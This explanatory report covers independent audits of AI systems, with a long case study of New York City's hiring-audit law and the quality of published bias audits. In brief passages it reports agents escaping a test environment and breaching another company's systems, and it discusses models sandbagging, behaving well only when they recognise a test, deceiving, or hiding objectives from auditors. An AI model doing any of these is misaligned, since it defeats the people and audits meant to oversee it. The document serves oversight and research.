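# Can mandatory independent audits verify what AI developers claim about safety and behaviour?

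## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

In an independent audit, an outside party compares evidence with stated criteria and gives a written conclusion. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's published figures against accounting rules, and investors who will never see the ledgers rely on the accountant's conclusion. An AI audit does the same for an AI system, or for the company that builds or uses it. The company might claim that its hiring software treats men and women alike, or that it tested a new chatbot for dangerous abilities before release. Customers and governments mostly can't check such claims themselves, because the company holds the records and test results.

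Researchers proposed independent audits of AI developers before legislatures took up the idea. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving auditors secure access to private information so that they could judge whether a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. New York City now requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. That requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

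### The parties and the parts

Accountants already have a vocabulary for auditing things other than accounts, and most of it applies to AI. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), their international standard for such work, requires at least three parties: the party responsible for the thing being examined, which for AI is usually the company; the auditor; and whoever will rely on the result, such as a regulator, a business customer, an insurer or a job applicant. The standard allows the company itself, a legislature or the people who will read the report to hire the auditor.

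An audit has four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. For example, a company might claim that its software for screening job applicants selects women at 0.9 times the rate of men. The criteria are the standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. In this case they cover what counts as being selected, which months to include, and how to treat applicants who didn't state their sex. The evidence might be records showing that the software selected 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 36% by the men's rate of 40% gives the impact ratio, 0.9. The conclusion is the auditor's written statement of whether the claim holds. Judging whether 0.9 is good enough requires another criterion, such as the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

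An audit's conclusion depends heavily on its criteria. ISAE 3000 gives the example of customer satisfaction. One person might measure it by the number of complaints the company resolved and another by the number of repeat purchases, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. For AI, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that criteria should let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain, which rules out a criterion such as "the system is ethical".

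The auditor can test the system directly or check the tests the company ran. Lam and colleagues, who are affiliated with an auditing firm and have done audits under New York's law, base their method on checking the company's tests. They argue that auditors who run their own tests are too close to those tests to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping.

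### What doesn't count as an audit

Companies test their own systems constantly, and some of that testing is very good, but it can't provide independent confirmation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict of interest in which the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early.

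Under ISAE 3000, an outside consultant's work generally serves only the client, and the two agree on its scope. An auditor writes for people other than the client and must be free to decide which checks to perform. Accountants also offer an intermediate service called agreed-upon procedures, in which the parties settle the checks in advance and the accountant reports the facts without drawing a conclusion.

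One recent AI investigation looks closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an audit. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

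Journalists, academics and non-profits also test AI systems without the developer's approval. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), they have played a critical role in exposing weaknesses, although their work isn't conventionally classed as auditing. They usually see only what the public can see, so they can catch a bad output but can rarely learn how the company ran a safety test or whether it withheld an unfavourable result.

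The literature uses the phrase "third party" inconsistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any auditor the developer hires, including a big accounting firm, as a second party, and counts only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired auditor "external" and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and anyone else the company didn't hire. Lam and colleagues accept a hired auditor as independent if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. The EU and Illinois both have the company hire its own auditor, so on the strictest definition neither requires a third-party audit.

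"Audit" also has a narrower sense. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that ISO standards reserve the word for examining processes and use "evaluation" for examining products. Legislators use "audit" for both.

A company that volunteers for an audit can set its terms. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks between AI developers and the outside evaluators they had chosen. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over full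 reports.

A law can take some of these choices away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a state senator filed that May, requires an annual audit and lists what the report must contain. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It still chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the result.

### How sure is the auditor?

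Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. It is never total, because auditors sample, rely on judgment, and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. ISAE 3000 therefore has two levels. For "reasonable" assurance, the higher level, the auditor works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, and then states positively that the company complied in all material respects, meaning in everything big enough to matter to a reader. For "limited" assurance, the auditor may examine fewer items and rely more on questioning staff, and then states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company failed to comply.

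A hurried reader could easily think those two sentences mean the same thing. The standard requires the auditor to warn that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, but it gives no percentage for either level. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs the EU's platform audits, requires reasonable assurance and defines it only as "high but not absolute". Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate four-level scale for AI. Under ISAE 3000, criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, so lowering the level doesn't make a badly framed claim auditable.

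The auditor's opinion can take several forms. A clean, or positive, opinion means that the auditor found the claim sound at the stated level of assurance. If one part of the claim is materially wrong, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" that part. If the error affects the whole claim, the opinion is adverse, or negative. A disclaimer of opinion means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company has neither passed nor failed.

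The EU's platform audits use three grades, "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". The middle grade is a pass, since the comments may concern the company's own benchmarks or possible improvements but not its compliance. A negative finding on any one legal duty makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.

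### Five kinds of claim

How much an audit can establish depends heavily on what kind of claim the company made. The five kinds below run roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

An output statistic describes what a system produces, as in "the tool selects women at 0.9 times the rate of men". An auditor can verify such a claim about last year's applicants by recounting, if the records are complete and accurate. For a claim about how the tool will treat future applicants, last year's applicants are a sample, so their number matters. With the 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the example above, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.80 to 1.01. With 10,000 of each, it narrows to between 0.87 and 0.93. The auditor can make this estimate without examining the software's internals. Goyal and colleagues found something similar when they simulated audits of 1,650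 small classifiers. More data and computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than deeper access to the model did. Those classifiers had five inputs each, so the finding is only suggestive for a commercial hiring tool.

A process claim describes what the company did, such as "we followed our safety framework". The framework is the company's published document on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Querying the model can't settle such a claim, so the auditor needs dated test results, release checklists, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff about how decisions are made. Repeating a sample of the company's tests would show whether it ran them as described. Good records can settle whether the company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was worth following. Under the Illinois amendment, the auditor must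 assess a process claim by reporting whether the developer "substantially complied" with duties that include following its own framework.

Most capability claims are negative, such as a developer's claim that a small model cannot break into a company's network unaided. Testing can refute such a claim with a single success but can never prove it. If an auditor runs 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the usual statistical bound still allows a success rate of up to 1% on tasks like those in the test, and an attacker may be able to try thousands of times or use better tools. The evidence therefore has to come from people who tried hard to make the model succeed, with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They also have to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Even then, the auditor can only sign a statement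 that a skilled team with specified tools and a specified amount of time did not succeed.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones that nobody has tested. "The model does not deceive users" is a claim about a disposition. To check it, an auditor needs a definition of deception that separates it from honest mistakes, a wide range of realistic situations, and records from actual use. The auditor also has to account for evaluation awareness, which is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass any number of them.

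Looking inside the model may help. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In their own lie-detection study, on four open language models, a first layer of internal activations was the access that mattered. Further access didn't always help with types of lie absent from the detector's training. This is an obstacle because the lies an auditor most needs to catch may be of a type nobody has catalogued. Evidence that would fully settle a claim about a model's dispositions probably doesn't exist yet.

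The last kind of claim is about adequacy, such as "our safeguards keep the risk acceptable". Verifying it involves most of the problems above, plus a value judgment. The auditor would need an estimate of the harm and its likelihood, tests of the safeguards against determined opponents, evidence about every system the company runs and how well it guards them from theft, and a threshold for "acceptable" set by someone other than the company. The threshold is usually missing. The Illinois amendment defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an event. The EU's auditors have to judge whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

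The order isn't strict, since a process claim with half its records missing can be harder to check than a simple capability claim. Companies and auditors can also replace a hard claim with an easier one. "The model does not deceive users" might become "the model gave false answers to fewer than 2% of 5,000 test questions", which an auditor could check in a week. The new claim is reasonable, but readers who mistake it for the original will think the audit showed much more than it did.

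### Three ways to fail

Sometimes no audit takes place because the company ignores the duty or decides that the law doesn't cover it, and nobody outside the company notices. Fixing this requires an authority that knows which companies must be audited and checks that the audits happen. Better testing methods don't help if no one carries out the audit.

An audit can check the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this an abstraction error, in which an auditor assumes that one part of a company is representative of the whole. For example, the auditor might find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but not examine a riskier model that only employees use. The report can then mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Fixing this means changing the audit's scope and criteria, ideally before the auditor starts.

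An auditor can also examine the right thing and reach a false conclusion. The company may have hidden something or supplied a testing environment that didn't match the real system, or the auditor may have missed the problem. Accountants call the chance of wrongly passing a claim "engagement risk". Under ISAE 3000, it depends on how prone the subject is to error, whether the company's own controls would catch an error, and whether the auditor's checks would. Better access, more skill and more independence all reduce this risk. They don't help with the other two failures, because engagement risk can be very low for a claim that nobody needed checked, and it doesn't apply to a company that never hired an auditor.

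## Who obeyed New York City's hiring-audit law?

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, but nobody knows what share of its employers obeyed. The best evidence is a study in which students searched for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 may have broken the law, or it may not have applied to them. Outsiders can't tell which, and the city has mostly not tried to find out.

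### What the law requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. It left enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which otherwise handles matters such as debt collectors and unpaid wages. The department went through two rounds of rule-making and postponed the start twice (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated hiring tool to screen candidates for a job in the city, or to decide on promotions. Remote jobs count if they report mainly to a city office. The duties fall on the employer even though most employers rent their tools from a software company, because the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. An employer with a covered tool has to arrange four things:

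1. The employer hires an independent auditor, meaning an expert with no financial stake in the employer or in the result, and repeats the audit every year.
2. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two (or how highly it scores them), and turns these rates into impact ratios.
3. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
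4. The employer tells candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. This notice is due at least ten business days ahead, according to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*.

The notice must also tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative. Most people can therefore avoid the employer's usual process only by not applying for the job. DLA Piper's client note, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), overstates the provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

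Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can post that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The city confirmed in its guidance that employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to Ogletree Deakins' *New York City releases new guidance*. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a bad result could be expensive under those.

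Each employer posts its audit summary on its own website, and there is no central repository, so anyone who wants to compare employers has to search for each summary. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a legal newsletter had found only five companies' results two months after the law took effect, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues had found reports from 14 employers a month earlier.

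Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total possible penalty is unclear. At one violation a day, the maximum is $547,500 a year.

### Two employers, one tool

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, an employer does this only by relying on the tool's score or ranking alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision.

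Suppose three employers rent the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and a skills test 30%. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and the skills test 30%, so it doesn't need one. The third splits the decision evenly between the score and an interview, and doesn't need an audit either, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. The software might be equally biased in all three cases, and an applicant rejected by all three would have no way of knowing which employer needed an audit.

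Most hiring decisions don't give a score a fixed percentage weight. A recruiter who glances at a score, reads the CV and makes up her mind may not know how much the score influenced her. The employer decides whether the law applies based on its own description of the process, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Wright and colleagues note that the law has no formal mechanism for challenging the decision.

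Companies are commonly left to decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, and Wright and colleagues don't consider New York's version unusual. It causes trouble there because the law relies on publicity. A tax authority can demand the books of someone who files no return, but a job applicant who finds no audit report has no similar power.

### The search

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for audit reports and notices as if they were looking for work. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings and removed false positives.

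| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Seven others had posted an audit but no visible notice, and two had posted a notice but no visible audit.

The documents were also hard to find. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. Employers put them in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, often next to privacy notices and diversity statements. The students had an hour's training in what to look for, but only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports.

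The 391 employers were not a representative sample, so the 18 with audit reports should not be read as 5% of New York employers. The researchers built their list mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, which tilts it towards professional jobs. They also added the top 100 internship providers and the employers from their own pilot study, in which they had already found 14 with audit reports. They drew the final 391 at random from a list of 511, so about 11 of those 14 should have been in the sample. If so, the researchers already knew about more than half of the 18, and a sample without those employers would probably have shown a lower figure.

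The non-profit Consumer Reports then emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, a claim that nobody outside those companies can check. Two others supplied an audit report. The last said that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply with the law. Twenty-six replies is a small sample, and employers that reply to Consumer Reports may not be typical.

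### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance because the public can't tell whether the absence of an audit is lawful. They list seven possible reasons why a search might find no audit, and the employer's legal position depends on which one applies.

| Why the search found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
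| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It paid for an audit and chose not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
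| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Arguable, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The study found 18 audit reports among 391 employers, but calculating a compliance rate also requires the number of those employers that the law covered, which the study does not provide. If the law covered 20 of them, 90% published an audit report. If it covered 200, the rate was 9%. Surveys suggest that AI hiring software is widespread, which makes the 90% rate hard to believe, but Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use it, let alone how many use it in a way that meets the "substantially assist" test.

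Even the number of employers that posted audits is a slightly unreliable measure of compliance, because a published audit doesn't prove that the employer had to publish one. Some companies publish as a precaution or because it looks good. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool at all.

To find out whether the law reduces discrimination, researchers would need to follow impact ratios across the city's employers over time, but they have only the ratios that employers chose to post.

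### Why pay for an audit and then hide it?

In a companion study, several auditors said some of their clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This looks irrational, since these employers have spent the money and are still breaking the law.

Wright and colleagues' explanation is legal risk. The law requires impact ratios, which are the numbers a discrimination lawyer would want. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but under the four-fifths rule it is a reason for federal investigators to look more closely, and a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Even a ratio above 0.8 carries some risk, because it isn't a guaranteed defence. An employer's lawyers may well advise that a city fine would be cheaper than complying.

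Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost far more than the city's penalties. But the one federal settlement over hiring software that they cite was for $365,000, less than the $547,500 that a year of maximum fines could cost. Whether an employer saves money by hiding a bad audit must therefore depend heavily on how likely the fine is. If an employer puts its chance of getting caught at 1%, a year of maximum fines has an expected cost of about $5,500, and hiding the audit could look cheaper than risking a discrimination case.

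The federal government has since become less of a threat to employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in 2025, according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Discrimination statutes still apply to automated decisions, and the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) preserves candidates' existing rights to sue. Employers probably have less reason to hide a bad result than they did in 2023, but they still have some.

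None of this proves that hiding bad results is common. Wright and colleagues found one suggestive case, an employer that took its report down before the study began. An archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't reply when they asked. Nearly all the ratios that employers did publish were above 0.8, which is what one would expect if employers with bad results didn't publish them, but also if the tools were fine.

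### The state audits the city

Null compliance means that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit broke the law or didn't need one. A regulator that can question employers and ask to see their tools could find out, so knowing who obeyed the law depends largely on whether the city tried.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The New York State Comptroller reached the opposite conclusion in a December 2025 audit. Timko and Schmidt's summary of the audit, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, reports that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it and instead waited for complaints.

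The Comptroller's office found only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the period it examined, July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Part of the reason is that rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it carried. Complaining was also difficult. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached the department that enforces the law. An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

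The state's auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. They found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one case of non-compliance. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper, it did not use the workbook or consult the office.

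The 17 are potential violations, and no court has ruled on them. But the 32 companies were on the list because researchers and civil-liberties campaigners had found their published audits. These employers had made the most visible effort to comply. The review didn't cover the much larger group that had published nothing, which would include any employer that ignored the law altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints, on a helpline that loses three quarters of test calls, would see no such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The second is stronger. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues",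 had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" to employers (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had found.

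The department has changed a great deal since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. On 1 October the department and two other city agencies warned that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

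Little of the department's new enforcement activity has visibly involved Local Law 144. The *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (March 2026) reports more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations over the previous year. In May, Levine testified about many cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer. He didn't mention Local Law 144 on either occasion. WilmerHale lists it among the laws the department enforces on algorithms, but cites no case or penalty under it. The department may be investigating employers quietly. If it has fined any of them this year, it has departed from its usual practice by not publicizing the fines.

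The department's new and proposed rules cover matters such as hotel fees, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots. None changes the "substantially assist" test, sets a pass mark or creates a repository. In May a council member, Julie Won, proposed an AI oversight office inside the department with an online complaints portal. A separate bill would give people who complain about violations of city AI rules 25% of any money the city recovers, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Either proposal might lead to more complaints, but a candidate would still have to suspect that a covered tool was involved.

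### The city's own algorithms

City agencies report on their own software under a different law, Local Law 35, and their reporting also looks sparse. The City of New York's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026) lists 86 algorithmic tools across the whole city government. The police department reported three, and the housing authority, the law department and the school construction authority reported none.

The city has no independent way to check whether those zeros are accurate. In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office pointed out that the latest report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June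 2026 to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted six positions for it but had announced little else.

Agencies at least have to report a number, and a journalist or an auditor could later show that a reported "0" is false. A private employer that decides Local Law 144 doesn't apply to it makes no statement. Requiring employers to declare that they use no covered tool would give an investigator a claim to check, though employers could still lie.

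### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues judge Local Law 144 more favourably than their findings might suggest. They think it has taken some first steps, and that its most promising effect is inside companies. An employer that takes the law seriously has to find out which tools it uses, record how they affect different groups, and discuss whether it needs them. The law has also created demand for a new auditing trade and made public some figures that employers would otherwise have kept private. As the first law of its kind anywhere, it was likely to have gaps.

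Their main proposal is for the law to cover any system that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would close the biggest loophole, and both employers in the CV example would then need an audit.

The evidence for the benefits inside companies is weak because it consists largely of employers' own statements that they had stopped using such tools in New York. It's also unclear whether stopping helps applicants. These employers presumably go back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires anyone to calculate the recruiters' impact ratios.

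## What do the published hiring audits show?

Most of the published audits can't establish whether an employer's hiring software treats groups equally, mostly because of problems with the data. Employers often don't know their applicants' race or sex, auditors may include other companies' applicants, and some audits used invented numbers. Local Law 144 specifies the formula and the arithmetic is simple, so this should be one of the easiest AI audits to get right.

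### The formula

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that picks candidates, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance in the hiring process. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule.

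Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women scored above it, the women's ratio is 48/52, or 0.92.

The department's worked examples use two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of them, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The rule doesn't require the auditor to conclude anything from these ratios, so the result is closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures than to an audit.

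The ratios are unstable when the most selected group is small, because every group's rate is divided by that group's rate. In one of the department's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men tie for the highest scoring rate, at 75%, but there are only four of them, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Black men would have dropped from 0.67 to about 0.50 with no change in any Black man's score.

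### What the audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

Wright and colleagues had found in *Null Compliance* that only nine of 386 ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. The two results count different things, so they need not contradict each other.

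| | Wright and colleagues | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Autumn 2023 | July 2023 to November 2024 |
| Material | 13 unique reports, posted by employers | 44 reports, posted by employers and software vendors |
| What they counted | Single ratios | Audits with at least one low ratio |
| Result | 9 of 386 below 0.8 | 53% of 116 |

If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8, scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one such ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in the worst audits, which would lower that figure, so the difference in samples must matter too. Gerchick and colleagues had an extra year of reports. They also counted each employer's posting separately, so a low ratio in a shared report could count several times, whereas Wright and colleagues counted identical reports once.

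An unbiased tool can also produce a low ratio, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. Suppose an unbiased tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and an auditor tests it on 100 people from each of the 14 combinations of race and sex. More than nine times in ten, at least one of the ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance. In Gerchick and colleagues' data, every low ratio came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, and none from a comparison by sex alone. Racial bias would produce that pattern, but so would chance, because a low ratio is much less likely to occur by chance when comparing two large groups than when comparing 14 smaller ones. In 41% of the results with low ratios, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The other 59% showed no clear trend. Chance is a poor explanation for low ratios in audits with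 very large samples, though.

The published audits could also understate the problem. In interviews reported by Wright and colleagues, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. If they are right, employers may be posting mainly the better results.

Some auditors didn't follow the formula. In 54% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these were audits of HireVue's tools by DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining results sometimes meant that the comparison group didn't have the highest rate. In other audits, a group's selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. For two HackerRank tools, including one that detects plagiarism, being selected was a bad outcome, so a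 low ratio, which someone skimming the table would take as a disadvantage, meant that the tool had flagged a group less often than others.

### Whose applicants?

The rule normally requires historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants. If there isn't enough for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use "test data", which the rule defines only as data that isn't historical. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

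Some audits used test data that could not show whether the hiring tool was biased. At least one generated fake applicants' scores with a standard random-number function in Python. With enough fake applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Another used test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Historical data can be nearly as uninformative, because an employer may rely on data pooled from many employers. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own records, but auditors at the firm BNH.AI pointed out in a 2023 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that there is no minimum share. Suppose other employers supply records on 50,000 men and 50,000 women, with selection rates of 50% and 48%. A small employer adds records on 250 men, of whom it selected 125, and 250 women,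 of whom it selected 50. Its own ratio is just 0.4, but adding its records lowers the pooled ratio only from 0.960 to 0.957. The employer can post the pooled ratio on its website without disclosing its own.

Pooling can also create a disparity that no individual employer has. Suppose a supermarket advances 60% of its applicants and a bank advances 20%, each at the same rate for men and women. If 80 of the supermarket's 100 applicants are men and 80 of the bank's 100 are women, the pooled figures show 52% of men advancing and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.54.

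Pooling data across employers has a legitimate use, because a company with 60 applicants a year can't learn much from its own figures, and a larger pool gives a steadier estimate of how the tool behaves in general. But an applicant who wants to know about one employer also needs that employer's figures, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the posting employer's data an audit contained. They found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling may explain this, but that wasn't clear from the reports.

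Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose the dates and places their data covers. Cen and Alur note that the law lets them exclude particular periods as long as they disclose it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write that a company could use any dataset, from anywhere and any time. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells software for these audits. The racial breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants weren't from New York. They want the city to require data from the last 12 months of New York hiring.

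An annual audit may not use newer data than the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a follow-up from 2024, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as their 2023 counterparts.

### Getting the records

Published reports rarely describe how the auditor obtained the data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The interviews suggest that auditors often struggled to get the data.

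The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often holds the records needed for it. Vendors didn't want to release them, citing proprietary systems and sensitive data, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also restricted access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. BNH.AI auditors writing for IAPP reported that in some cases the vendor held the scores while only the employer held applicants' race and sex, so the auditor couldn't calculate anything until both companies cooperated.

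Once they had the records, auditors had to decide which ones to use. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do this, but the published summary might not show it if they did.

Honest auditors can also introduce bias by accident. One interviewee said that some clients were "frugal" with data at first but gave full access once the initial results showed a problem. This means that bad results are rechecked, but good results that arose by chance may not be. If one audit in five of an unbiased tool fails by chance, and each failure gets one independent retest, only one in 25 will still fail. Retesting failures would also make a biased tool more likely to pass.

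Even counting applicants requires judgment. The BNH.AI auditors found that some people had applied for dozens of jobs at one company, and the tool had assessed them afresh each time. Counting every application gives these people extra weight, but removing some could look like cherry-picking. The rule doesn't specify which to do, so two careful auditors could get different ratios from the same records.

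### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The biggest problem is missing demographic data. Applicants usually don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined included some who hadn't. In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were.

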